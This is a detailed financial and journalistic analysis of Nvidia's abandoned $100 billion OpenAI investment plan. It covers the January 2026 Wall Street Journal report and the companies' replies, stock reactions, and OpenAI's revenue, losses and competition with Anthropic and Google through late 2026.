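| **Who loses if demand fails?** | Nvidia as a shareholder, and as owner of the chips if it leases them, along with OpenAI's lenders | AMD loses sales, and OpenAI still owes for the first gigawatt | Microsoft if Anthropic cannot pay for Azure, and both investors as shareholders |

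AMD is less exposed to a slump than Nvidia would have been under the letter, because AMD has put no cash into OpenAI. But it has to order silicon wafers and parts long before it sells a finished chip. If OpenAI stopped after one gigawatt, AMD could be left with components it had bought for later ones. In March 2026 AMD had $25.7 billion of unconditional commitments, mostly due that year, for supplies and services across its whole business. It had also guaranteed up to $4.1 billion of data center leases for unnamed partners, so the warrant was not its only way of helping customers grow.

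Microsoft protects Nvidia in the Anthropic deal. If Anthropic stopped paying, Microsoft could offer the capacity to other Azure customers, and Nvidia would normally have been paid for the systems already, so it would lose only its investment. Under the September letter, OpenAI wanted to deal with Nvidia directly and use the systems in its own data centers. No company with Microsoft's finances would have shielded Nvidia from a default, and OpenAI's lenders would have had the same worry. That is a good reason, apart from the deal's size, why the letter was harder to turn into a contract.

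The AMD deal also shows that OpenAI could sign a large and complicated supply contract that autumn. The deal avoided one difficulty in the Nvidia talks, because AMD's shares had a market price, while Nvidia would have had to agree on a value for OpenAI's shares. Nobody outside the companies knows how long AMD and OpenAI had been negotiating, so the quick signing does not prove that Nvidia was stalling.

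### Did AMD's deal weaken the case for Nvidia's investment?

There is a plausible argument that it did. Cash from Nvidia would have freed other money for OpenAI to spend on AMD's chips, and the warrant gave OpenAI a financial reason to prefer them. Nvidia would also have owned part of a company that might own 9% of AMD, so investors could reasonably wonder why Nvidia should fund it.

But this is conjecture, and Nvidia's later actions mostly point against it. Kress was still describing work on a definitive agreement in November and December, well after AMD's announcement. Nvidia also agreed to invest in Anthropic while Amazon, which designs its own AI chips, remained Anthropic's "primary cloud provider and training partner", so using a rival's processors evidently did not rule out an investment. Anthropic has since turned to AMD as well, for two gigawatts of MI450 GPUs, and AMD will invest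 up to $5 billion in Anthropic, according to *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* (James, 2026).

OpenAI had committed to one gigawatt from AMD, while the plan in the Nvidia letter was for at least ten, and a company short of processors could use both. Competition from AMD may even have given Nvidia more reason to invest, to keep a customer that could buy elsewhere. According to Colliander, Bob O'Donnell of Technalysis Research thought AMD's incentives had won it some sales, but that pent-up demand for a serious alternative to Nvidia mattered more. If O'Donnell is right, OpenAI would probably have bought from AMD whether or not Nvidia invested.

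## The Wall Street Journal's report of 30 January 2026, and the replies to it

The Wall Street Journal reported on Friday 30 January 2026 that the $100 billion plan had stalled. The companies still had no contract four months after signing their letter of intent. Over the next four days, Huang answered questions about the report three times, Altman and Oracle posted replies on X, and Nvidia's shares fell more than 5%. Hardly any of the replies disputed what the Journal had reported about the deal itself, though most sounded like denials.

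### What the Journal claimed

The Journal made several claims, which Reuters' *Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI has stalled* and The Decoder's *Nvidia is reportedly investing $20 billion in OpenAI* (2026) both summarized:

- The plan had stalled after some people inside Nvidia expressed doubts about it. Talks had never got past an early stage, though OpenAI had expected to finish them within weeks.
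- Huang had been telling industry associates for months that the $100 billion agreement was nonbinding and unfinished.
- Huang had privately criticized a lack of discipline in the way OpenAI ran its business.
- Huang was worried about the competition OpenAI faced from Google and Anthropic.
- The companies were rethinking their partnership. They were now discussing a smaller purchase of shares, worth tens of billions of dollars, in the funding round OpenAI was then holding.

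According to The Decoder's account of the Journal's report, Huang still thought it made sense to support OpenAI financially, probably because it was one of Nvidia's biggest customers.

Some retellings went further than the Journal's report. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Halts Plan to Invest $100 Billion in OpenAI, WSJ Says* (2026) described the negotiations as having "broken down", whereas the Journal reported that they had stalled and that the companies were still discussing a smaller sum.

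### One report behind many headlines

The Journal attributed its account to people familiar with the matter, who could have included Nvidia executives, members of OpenAI's finance team, bankers or other investors in the funding round. Anyone on either negotiating team would have known whether the talks were moving, but the doubts inside Nvidia would have been visible mainly to people who worked there. Huang's private remarks could have come from the associates who heard them, or from people who only heard about them later.

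Reuters paraphrased the criticism of OpenAI's discipline without quoting Huang, so it is hard to tell whether he was seriously objecting to the deal or grumbling about a customer.

Reuters and Bloomberg quickly covered the story, but at first they relayed the Journal's findings, so the many headlines that weekend added very little evidence. On Monday, Reuters published its own reporting about OpenAI and Nvidia's chips.

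### Friday's statements, and Huang in Taipei

Nvidia first replied with a two-sentence statement to Reuters, saying it had been "OpenAI's preferred partner for the last 10 years" and looked forward to more work together. The company did not dispute any of the claims there.

OpenAI did not immediately answer Reuters, but a spokesperson told the Journal that the two companies' teams were "actively working through details". The spokesperson mildly disputed the word "stalled" while admitting that the details were still not settled.

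Huang hosted a dinner in Taipei for Nvidia's Taiwanese suppliers on Saturday 31 January. Reporters there asked him about the Journal's story. His answer, "That's complete nonsense", was reported around the world, often without the question. According to AFP's *Nvidia boss insists 'huge' investment in OpenAI on track* (2026), he was responding to reports that he was unhappy with OpenAI. Wu (2026), in *Nvidia CEO signals investment in OpenAI round may be largest yet*, described the question in much the same way.

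Huang denied being unhappy with OpenAI, but he agreed with the Journal about the money. He said Nvidia would invest a "huge" sum in OpenAI's current funding round, "probably the largest investment we've ever made". Asked whether it would be $100 billion, he answered, "No, no, nothing like that" (Ma, 2026, *Nvidia CEO denies 'nonsense' report he's unhappy with OpenAI*).

The coverage was confusing partly because two sums of $100 billion were in the news. One was the most that Nvidia might invest over several years under the September letter. The other was the amount OpenAI hoped to raise from all its investors in the current round. According to Wu, Amazon was discussing up to $50 billion of that, Altman had met investors in the Middle East, and the round might value OpenAI at $750 billion to $830 billion. Huang was promising to contribute to the current round, but a reader who saw only that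 a "huge" investment was going ahead could easily have thought he meant the plan in the September letter.

The delay might also leave Nvidia with a smaller stake for the same money. At September's valuation, $10 billion would have bought about 2% of OpenAI, but at a valuation of $830 billion it would buy about 1.2%.

### "Never a commitment"

Huang went further on Sunday 1 February, telling reporters in Taipei, "It was never a commitment" (Wu and Lichtenberg, 2026, *Pledge to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was 'never a commitment'*). He said OpenAI had "invited us to invest up to $100 billion" and Nvidia was honored, "but we will invest one step at a time".

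The first part was accurate, as Nvidia's filings and finance chief had already made clear. But describing the investment as an invitation implied that Nvidia could decline it. The September announcement gave a different impression, because in it Nvidia stated its intention to invest and Huang called the project the largest infrastructure project in history.

Huang's phrase "one step at a time" fits the Journal's claim that the companies had turned from the September plan to an ordinary purchase of shares. The September plan also had stages, but they depended on how much OpenAI built. Huang was now saying that Nvidia would consider OpenAI's funding rounds one by one, and an investor in a funding round buys shares at an agreed price whether or not the company has finished a data center.

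A reporter also asked whether the first gigawatt was on schedule. Huang did not say whether it would be on time. He said that was "up to OpenAI", adding, "It's their infrastructure." OpenAI did own the project, but the answer was notably cool given that the two companies had jointly promised the gigawatt for the second half of 2026.

### Oracle tries to reassure its investors

Oracle also had a lot at stake in whether OpenAI, which was losing money, could raise more. At the end of November 2025, Oracle had $523 billion of contracted sales that it had not yet earned, and OpenAI accounted for $300 billion (57%) of that total, according to Asianet Newsable's *Is Nvidia's $100B Deal With OpenAI Stalled*.

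On Sunday evening, 1 February, Oracle announced that it would raise up to $50 billion in debt and shares during 2026 to build more data centers. Investors seemed to like the plan, and Oracle's shares were up about 2% early on Monday. Then Oracle posted on X that "the Nvidia-OpenAI deal has zero impact on our financial relationship with OpenAI". It said it remained "highly confident" that OpenAI could raise funds and meet its commitments.

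The shares began to fall within minutes, according to *Oracle said it was 'highly confident in OpenAI's ability to raise funds'* (Roytburg, 2026). They had been trading at around $168 and closed at $160.06, down 2.79% on the day. Alex Kolicich, a venture capitalist, wrote, "This is literally bank-run language." He was comparing Oracle's statement to a bank's announcement that its deposits are safe, which can make depositors wonder why the bank needed to say so.

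Oracle's claim of "zero impact" was true in a narrow sense, because OpenAI owed Oracle the same amount whether or not Nvidia invested. But if Nvidia invested less, OpenAI would have to find more of the money elsewhere, so Oracle's chance of being paid depended partly on Nvidia.

The post may not explain the whole fall. The brokerage Piper Sandler cut its target price for Oracle from $290 to $240, citing weakness in the company's underlying business and in software generally. Oracle's lenders also seemed to become more comfortable that day. The price of its five-year credit default swaps, which insure lenders against default, fell 17%. Selling new shares could explain some of the difference between the two markets, since it gives a company more cash to repay its debts but leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the business. Roytburg thought the shareholders were reacting to their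 exposure to OpenAI. That is plausible because the share price turned so quickly, but one afternoon's trading isn't enough to prove it.

### Reuters on OpenAI's search for faster chips

The Journal had reported Nvidia's doubts about OpenAI. On 2 February, Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI is unsatisfied with some Nvidia chips and looking for alternatives* (2026) reported that OpenAI had doubts about Nvidia too. Seven of Reuters' eight sources said OpenAI was unhappy with how fast Nvidia's hardware could produce answers for users on certain tasks, such as writing software.

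The complaint concerned inference, which spends more time than training does on fetching data from memory and less on arithmetic. Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs keep most of their memory outside the processor, which makes fetching data slower. Some competing designs put a large amount of SRAM, a fast, expensive type of memory, on the same piece of silicon as the processor. One source told Reuters that the problem had become especially visible in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and that staff blamed some of Codex's weakness on Nvidia's hardware.

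OpenAI was not planning to replace Nvidia. One of the sources said the new hardware would eventually meet about 10% of OpenAI's inference needs, a figure that did not cover training.

OpenAI's public statements confirm parts of the Reuters story, namely that the company was buying other chips and that it wanted them for speed. It announced a deal with the chipmaker Cerebras in January. On 30 January, the day the Journal's story appeared, Altman told reporters that customers for OpenAI's coding models would "put a big premium on speed", and that Cerebras was one way to supply it.

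Reuters also reported that OpenAI had been talking to Groq, another maker of fast inference chips, until Nvidia ended the talks by licensing Groq's technology for $20 billion. Nvidia's annual report, published later that month, confirms that Nvidia took a nonexclusive license and hired some of Groq's employees. The price in the filing was lower, at $13 billion on closing and $4 billion payable within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). The claim that the license ended OpenAI's talks with Groq comes from a single unnamed source.

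The sources had complained about speed for particular users, which neither company addressed in its statement to Reuters. An OpenAI spokesperson said Nvidia powered the vast majority of OpenAI's inference fleet and gave the best performance per dollar. Nvidia also stressed performance and the total cost of ownership "at scale". Neither statement answers the complaint, because a chip can be the cheapest way to serve millions of people and still be too slow for a programmer who wants quick responses.

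In the same story, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that shifts in OpenAI's product plans had changed the kind of computing it needed and "bogged down" its talks with Nvidia. This supports the Journal's claim that the talks were in difficulty, though the Journal's sources attributed the difficulty to doubts at Nvidia. The two explanations could both be true, since neither company had much reason to sign for 10 gigawatts of systems if OpenAI might soon want a different mix.

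### Altman's reply

On X that Monday, Altman wrote that OpenAI loved working with Nvidia, which made "the best AI chips in the world", and hoped to remain a huge customer for many years. He said he didn't understand the source of "all this insanity".

Journalists disagreed about which story Altman's post was answering. Asianet Newsable treated it as a response to the Journal. Gairola (2026), in *Sam Altman Pushes Back On Report Claiming OpenAI Unhappy*, linked it to the Reuters story, as did Gallagher (2026), in *OpenAI's Altman Says Nvidia Makes the Best AI Chips in the World*. The Reuters story fits the post's wording better, because Altman wrote about chips and being a customer. He did not mention Nvidia's investment, so the post is no evidence either way about whether the $100 billion plan had stalled.

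Sachin Katti, who led OpenAI's computing infrastructure, wrote a longer post late on Monday. Katti called Nvidia "our most important partner for both training and inference" and said OpenAI's computing capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. The 10 gigawatts in the September letter would have been more than five times the 2025 capacity.

Katti also wrote that OpenAI's "entire compute fleet" ran on Nvidia GPUs, a stronger claim than the spokesperson's "vast majority". Katti named Cerebras, AMD and Broadcom as partners that OpenAI was deliberately adding. Like Altman, Katti praised Nvidia's products but did not mention its investment.

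That evening the CNBC reporter Kristina Partsinevelos posted that Nvidia was taking part in OpenAI's current round and that this was separate from the September plan.

### "The first deal is on"

Huang gave his most confusing answer on Tuesday 3 February, on the CNBC program "Mad Money". The host, Jim Cramer, doubted the press reports and wondered on air whether somebody wanted to kill the deal. His first question combined the claims that Huang wanted to walk away from the $100 billion, that the investment had stalled, and that there was "a lot of private criticism". Huang replied that there was "no controversy at all" and called it "complete nonsense", according to the transcript, CNBC's *Nvidia Founder & CEO Jensen Huang and Dassault Systemes CEO Pascal Daloz* (2026).

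This denial was broader than the one in Taipei because Cramer's question was broader. But in the rest of his answer, Huang talked only about the current funding round. He said that OpenAI was inviting Nvidia to invest in each of its rounds and that Nvidia "will consider every single one".

Cramer pointed out that the September deal, at $10 billion per gigawatt, was separate from a funding round before a stock market listing, and asked whether the September deal was on or off. "The first deal is on," Huang said.

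This appears to contradict the Journal, but Huang seems to have been counting OpenAI's current round as the first deal and its listing as the second. Right afterwards he described a round that OpenAI would hold before its listing, saying "if that round is on, then we're in", and then said Nvidia would also like to take part in the listing. Cramer had called the September plan a "round" too, which made the deals easy to confuse. Huang may have meant that the $100 billion plan was still on, but that is hard to reconcile with what he had told reporters two days earlier.

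"Mad Money" ran from 6 p.m. to 7 p.m. in New York. At 6:18 p.m., Bloomberg's *Nvidia Nears Deal to Invest $20 Billion in OpenAI Round* (2026) gave the size of the investment Huang was describing. People familiar with the matter said Nvidia's contribution was nearly complete, but that the terms could still change. Both companies declined to comment. Earlier rumors of as much as $30 billion, noted by The Decoder, turned out to be closer to the actual amount.

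### What happened to the shares

The Journal seems to have first published its story after the stock market closed on Friday. Bloomberg's account of it is timestamped 7:35 p.m. New York time, three and a half hours after the close. Investors could therefore consider Huang's weekend comments before trading opened on Monday.

| | Close on Monday 2 February | Close on Tuesday 3 February |
|---|---|---|
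| **Nvidia** | $185.61, down 2.89% | $180.32, down 2.85% |
| **Oracle** | $160.06, down 2.79% | |
| **S&P 500** | Up on the day | Down 0.8% |
| **Nasdaq Composite** | | Down 1.4% |

Nvidia's shares fell by almost the same amount on Monday and Tuesday, but Monday's fall is better evidence of concern about OpenAI because the wider market rose that day. On Tuesday, technology shares fell generally. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) reports that an index of semiconductor companies fell 2.1% and Microsoft fell 2.87%. Most of Nvidia's fall on Tuesday could have been part of this wider decline, though Briefing.com also connected Nvidia's fall to the Reuters story about OpenAI's search for other chips.

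Nvidia lost roughly $134 billion of market value on Monday and $260 billion over the two days. Its shares closed on 3 February slightly below their close on the day of the September announcement. Four months of other news had also moved the shares, so this doesn't mean the market had priced in the $100 billion plan and then priced it out.

The investment alone does not easily explain the size of Monday's fall. Investing less in OpenAI would leave Nvidia with more cash, and Nvidia had not included the September plan in its revenue forecast. Investors may have been worried about lost chip sales, or about what Huang's reported opinion implied for OpenAI's other suppliers. They were already uneasy, and Microsoft had lost about $360 billion of market value the week before. Roytburg thought investors were punishing the company partly for disclosing that 45% of its contracted commercial sales came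 from OpenAI.

### How the claims stand up

The Journal's claim that the plan was nonbinding and unfinished is the easiest to verify, because Nvidia's earlier announcement and filings confirm it. Those documents can't confirm that Huang had been stressing this to associates in private, as the Journal reported. But he told reporters the same thing within two days of the story, so it is easy to believe he had said it before.

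Huang confirmed the claim about size, saying that Nvidia would invest in the current round, that the sum would probably be its largest investment ever, and that it would be nothing like $100 billion. Nvidia had already agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so a larger investment that was still far below $100 billion was very likely to be in the tens of billions. Nvidia later invested $30 billion (Sen, 2026, *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia's $30 Billion OpenAI Investment 'Might Be The Last'*).

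Whether the $100 billion plan had "stalled" by 30 January is a matter of judgment, but later events support the Journal's account. In its annual report of 25 February, Nvidia said it was still "finalizing an investment and partnership agreement with OpenAI" and warned that it might not complete one. On 4 March Huang said the opportunity to invest $100 billion was "probably not in the cards", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Huang Rules Out $100 Billion OpenAI Investment* (2026). The companies were evidently still talking in January, as OpenAI's statement that the teams were working through details suggests, but they were making much faster progress on the smaller investment.

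In March, Huang attributed the change to OpenAI's plan to go public, which would end Nvidia's chance to invest in it as a private company. He did not mention any doubts at Nvidia. The Journal was right about the outcome, but its explanation remains unproven. Neither Nvidia's Friday statement nor Huang's remarks in Taipei addressed whether other people at the company had misgivings. It would be surprising if nobody did, since Nvidia was considering investing more than all its cash and securities in a customer with heavy losses. But that only makes the claim believable, and Reuters' source blamed OpenAI's changing needs instead.

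The claims about Huang's private opinions are the ones that rest on unnamed sources and that he denied. In Taipei he called the idea that he was unhappy with OpenAI "nonsense", and on CNBC he rejected a question that mentioned private criticism. He was the only person quoted who could speak with authority about his own views.

He also had strong reasons to deny the claims whether or not they were true. Nvidia was about to buy a large stake in OpenAI, OpenAI was a major user of its chips, and Nvidia's shares were falling by the time of the CNBC interview. A chief executive in that position would be unlikely to agree publicly that the customer lacked discipline. His denial also did not fully answer the claim, because a person can believe in a company, enjoy working with its chief executive, invest billions in it, and still think it spends carelessly.

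The Journal's accuracy on other points is some evidence for its report that Huang complained, but less than it might seem. Its sources were right that the plan was nonbinding, but anyone could have read that in Nvidia's filings. They were also right about a stake of tens of billions of dollars, which was harder to know, although rumors about Nvidia's part in the round were circulating at about the same time. The people who knew about the negotiations also may not have been the people who heard Huang complain.

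The reported worry about Google and Anthropic is somewhat easier to believe, because it matches Nvidia's commercial interests. As Reuters noted, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude both run heavily on processors that Google designed. If users left ChatGPT for those products, some computing would move away from Nvidia's chips, so Huang had good reason to watch OpenAI's competitors even if he was delighted with OpenAI.

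Huang probably criticized how OpenAI ran its business. Only he and the people he spoke to can know how strongly he put it and whether it affected Nvidia's decision, but outsiders can compare the reported criticism with OpenAI's spending and results.

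## Whether OpenAI's results bear out the reported criticism

The Journal's sources said Huang worried that OpenAI ran its business without discipline and that it faced strong competition from Google and Anthropic. By December 2026, Anthropic was selling more than OpenAI and losing far less money. OpenAI's revenue had beaten the January forecasts, but its spending had exceeded them by much more. These results support the worry about competition, but the worry about discipline is harder to judge because OpenAI expects much of its spending to pay off in later years.

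### What the public knew in January 2026

OpenAI was growing very quickly. On 18 January, its finance chief, Friar (2026), wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that its annualized revenue was more than $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024 and $2 billion in 2023. Annualized revenue projects a recent period's sales over a full year, so a growing company's figure is higher than its actual sales for the year.

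Ten days later, US senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), who feared that OpenAI would seek a government bailout, collected the reported figures in a letter to Altman. She cites articles in The Wall Street Journal, Tech in Asia and The Register, and posts on X by Altman and the journalist Joe Weisenthal.

| | Amount | Years covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Annualized revenue** | More than $20 billion | 2025 | Friar |
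| **Net loss** | $13.5 billion | First half of 2025 | Tech in Asia |
| **Net loss, estimated** | $11.5 billion | Third quarter of 2025 | The Register |
| **Forecast revenue** | $30 billion, then $60 billion | 2026 and 2027 | The Wall Street Journal |
| **Forecast loss** | $40 billion | 2027 | The Wall Street Journal |
| **Forecast cash burn** | More than $140 billion | 2024 to 2029 | Weisenthal |
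| **Spending commitments** | About $1.4 trillion | The eight years to 2033 | Altman |

The commitments averaged $175 billion a year, nearly nine times OpenAI's annualized revenue. OpenAI expected to become profitable only in 2030.

Warren calculated that even if OpenAI took in $100 billion in 2028 and $200 billion in each of the next five years, it would fall $300 billion short of its commitments. This rough calculation leaves out the $90 billion that OpenAI expected to earn in 2026 and 2027 and any growth after 2029, both of which would narrow the gap. But it also counts all revenue as available for computing, when OpenAI has to pay its staff and other bills too.

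The word "commitments" was also too strong for some of the $1.4 trillion. Warren wrote, as one example, that OpenAI had "agreed to purchase" 10 gigawatts from Nvidia, but the letter of intent bound neither company to that. OpenAI's AMD contract included a binding order for only one of the six gigawatts. OpenAI could therefore have spent much less than $1.4 trillion without breaking a contract, though how much less is unknown.

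Outsiders had no audited accounts until June 2026, when the 2025 figures leaked to the blogger Ed Zitron and the Financial Times (Garfinkle, 2026, *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*). Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reported revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.9 billion. The "8X" refers to the net loss, which rose from $5.1 billion to $38.5 billion. Much of the increase came from a $41.6 billion accounting charge, mostly unrelated to running the business, in the year OpenAI became a for-profit company.

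The operating figures are a better guide to discipline, and they are mixed. OpenAI lost $1.60 for each dollar of revenue in 2025, down from $2.37 in 2024. But its sales and marketing costs grew faster than its revenue, from $1.1 billion to $5.7 billion. Nvidia already owned shares in OpenAI and was negotiating to buy more, so Huang had probably seen better information than the public had.

### OpenAI's argument that computing limits its revenue

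In OpenAI's defence, Friar argued that it could sell nearly all the computing it could get. Between 2023 and 2025 its capacity grew 9.5 times, to the 1.9 gigawatts that Katti later cited, while its annualized revenue grew about 10 times. Friar wrote that OpenAI's ability to serve customers "directly tracks available compute" and that more compute would have brought in revenue sooner. If that is right, it makes sense to order capacity years ahead, because a company needs the chips before it can earn the revenue.

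The numbers fit this argument, but sales growth could also have driven the computing purchases, since a company whose sales are rising tenfold will buy more computing to keep up. OpenAI also uses much of its capacity to train models, which brings in no money until people pay to use them.

Friar's figures work out to roughly $10 billion of annualized revenue per gigawatt in all three years. Epoch AI estimated that owning and running a gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $8.5 billion a year. The comparison is only approximate, because Friar did not say how she counted gigawatts and OpenAI rents capacity from companies that want a profit. Still, it suggests that more computing would increase OpenAI's revenue without necessarily bringing it much closer to profit, unless revenue per gigawatt rose or the cost fell.

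Friar had also answered the charge of indiscipline twelve days before the Journal printed it. She said OpenAI kept "the balance sheet light" by using partners' data centers instead of owning them, signed flexible contracts, and committed capital "in tranches against real demand signals". This protected OpenAI but left its partners to borrow the money, so Oracle's lenders would not have seen it as restraint. Warren cited a Financial Times estimate that OpenAI's partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centers for it.

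Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested in November 2025 that the federal government could provide a "backstop" for financing data center chips. Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centers. Friar's remark did not help OpenAI's case, because it implied that she saw a need for a financially stronger party to back the spending.

### The spending target fell, then rose again

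In February 2026, soon after the Journal's story, OpenAI told investors that it was aiming to spend around $600 billion on computing by 2030. Spread over the five years from 2026 to 2030, that is $120 billion a year, about 30% below the earlier average of $175 billion. The drop from the earlier total of $1.4 trillion is larger, at more than half, because the two totals cover different periods.

The cut did not last. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that a presentation OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal put its spending from 2026 to 2030 at about $856 billion, or $171 billion a year. That is almost back to the pace of the original commitments. Stan cautioned that the February figure was for computing and the July figure for "computing power and infrastructure", so different definitions may explain some of the increase.

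The same presentation forecast that OpenAI would burn $278 billion between 2026 and 2030, down from the $305 billion it had projected in May. OpenAI could plan to spend more and burn less partly because its partners were paying for much of the construction and it was counting on much higher sales. July's forecast for 2030 revenue was $350 billion, up from the $200 billion that Warren had cited in January.

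*Building abundant intelligence* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 31 July, defended the spending by arguing that cheaper and more capable AI makes more work worth doing, so adoption and revenue grow. This is a reasonable account of how demand might expand, but it gives no reason to think demand will grow fast enough to cover $171 billion a year.

### How $70 billion became $50 billion

In September 2026, Axios and other outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached $70 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gives the correct figure as $50 billion. OpenAI had not lost any sales, but had raised its figure to match Anthropic's way of counting because some investors wanted to compare the two companies.

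OpenAI and Anthropic count revenue from sales through cloud providers differently. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service on a cloud company's platform, and the cloud company keeps, say, $20. Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and the $20 as an expense, which is called gross counting. On certain partner sales, OpenAI counts only the $80 it receives, which is called net counting. Mills reported that both methods comply with American accounting rules. Which one applies depends on details such as who controls the customer relationship.

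Both companies have the same $80 left to spend on everything else, so the method changes revenue but not profit or loss. It also changes profit margins and any claim about which company is bigger. Part of the jump from OpenAI's earlier figures to September's $70 billion came from a change of method.

### Faster growth, and then a plateau

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, up almost 50% from the second quarter and nearly three times the level of a year before. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a republished Bloomberg story, attributes the growth to competitive new models, a focus on AI agents and "aggressive price cuts".

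*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) puts OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the quarter at $10.9 billion. The second-quarter loss was $10.1 billion, on revenue of $6.7 billion. Losses fell from 150% of revenue to 109%, but costs rose by about $4.1 billion while revenue rose by $3.3 billion, a cost increase of about $1.24 for each additional dollar of revenue.

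OpenAI's annualized revenue then stopped growing. At the end of November it was roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's internal expectations, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The figures came from a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. OpenAI told Forlini that it was "rapidly growing" and that its annualized revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter. That may well be true, but the plateau came after the third quarter.

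Two months is a short time, and the measure is imprecise. According to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), OpenAI combines money from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products. OpenAI declined to explain its method to Forlini.

A billing error also made the figures harder to interpret. OpenAI undercharged most users for GPT-6.2, the model it launched on 17 November, and had corrected the mistake by 25 November, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*. The error may have hidden some of the new model's benefit to sales, but it cannot explain why revenue was flat in October.

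The plateau counts against Friar's argument. The Journal's sources blamed it on GPT-6.2's poor reception and on customers who were not spending more, both problems of demand. A company short of capacity also does not usually cut its prices aggressively, though OpenAI may have found cheaper ways to run its models. A shortage of computing may well have held back OpenAI's revenue in 2024 and 2025, but it does not seem to have been the main limit in the autumn of 2026.

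### Cash burn 80% over forecast

OpenAI kept spending while its revenue stalled. It is on track to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, roughly 80% more than it had forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

*OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of that report, gave the original February forecast as $25 billion. OpenAI had burned $8 billion in 2025 and only $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so most of the increase came later in the year. The main causes were large computing contracts and hardware development, including OpenAI's own AI chip and a consumer device.

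OpenAI's sales also beat its forecasts, but by less. It now expects 2026 revenue of $35 billion, $5 billion more than the forecast Warren cited, while its cash burn will be $20 billion more than it planned in February. OpenAI has told investors to expect $105 billion of revenue and another $40 billion of cash burn in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*).

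The plateau poses little risk to the 2026 revenue figure, because three months at a $50 billion annual pace bring in $12.5 billion, close to what OpenAI expects for the fourth quarter. It is a much bigger problem for 2027, when OpenAI would have to average more than twice its November pace to take in $105 billion.

OpenAI had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, by 杨's account, enough to cover its expected cash burn for about two and a half years. But investors have become more cautious. OpenAI has had trouble completing a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target valuation and the amount it sought. It also has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

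### Anthropic overtakes, and Google gains

In January 2026, the worry about Anthropic was still a prediction, because OpenAI was the larger company. Anthropic overtook it in the second quarter. The companies' reported growth rates allow a rough reconstruction of the year:

| Revenue in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **First quarter** | About $5.7 billion | About $4.7 billion |
| **Second quarter** | $6.7 billion | About $11.5 billion |
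| **Third quarter** | $10 billion | $17 billion |

Anthropic counts revenue gross, which exaggerates its lead over OpenAI. If September's figures of $70 billion and $50 billion cover the same sales, gross counting raised OpenAI's revenue by 40%. The same increase would bring OpenAI's third-quarter revenue to about $14 billion, still well below Anthropic's $17 billion. The real adjustment could differ, but it would have to be 70% to close the gap.

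The difference in losses is far larger, and gross counting does not affect it. OpenAI's operating loss for the third quarter, including staff pay in shares, was about $13.5 billion, while Anthropic's was $567 million. Speaking about their valuations, one investor in both companies told the Financial Times, "They do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another."

Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, slightly below OpenAI's rate. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, before $5 billion of short-term computing pushed it into a loss in the third. The loss gives some support to OpenAI's policy of ordering early, since a company that underestimates demand may have to buy capacity in a hurry.

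Anthropic has also committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, $70 billion of it within a year, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). This is slightly more than the $856 billion in OpenAI's July presentation. Competing at this level evidently requires enormous commitments, so they are poor evidence by themselves that OpenAI is reckless. But Anthropic has more revenue than OpenAI, and much smaller losses, to set against its commitments.

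Google is harder to compare by revenue because it can fund its Gemini models from its advertising business. Forlini reported that users had received Google's Neon model well since its release in late November, and that it was gaining market share on OpenRouter, a service through which developers buy access to many companies' models. OpenRouter's customers are only a small part of the market, so this is limited evidence of Google's progress.

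Opinions of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2, have been mixed. One early tester "genuinely hated" parts of it and ranked it below Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for programming, but was very impressed by its ability to operate a computer. One tester's view is weak evidence, and model rankings change with almost every release. Revenue is a better guide to whether rivals are taking OpenAI's business, and by that measure Anthropic clearly did well in 2026.

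### Whether growth justified the spending

The case for OpenAI is stronger than headlines about its losses suggest. Including stock-based pay, it lost about $1.35 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $1.60 in 2025 and $2.37 in 2024. It nearly tripled its revenue in a year and beat its own sales forecast. A company growing that fast will usually seem to overspend, because it pays for capacity before customers pay to use it. If revenue reaches $105 billion in 2027, the $45 billion burned in 2026 will probably look like a good investment.

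But OpenAI expected to burn $25 billion and burned $45 billion, so it either lost control of its budget or changed its mind about it. Neither is reassuring to a supplier considering a $100 billion investment. OpenAI also returned to something like its original spending plans within months of telling investors it had scaled them back. Its growth stalled just after it raised its spending, as a worried investor would have feared in January.

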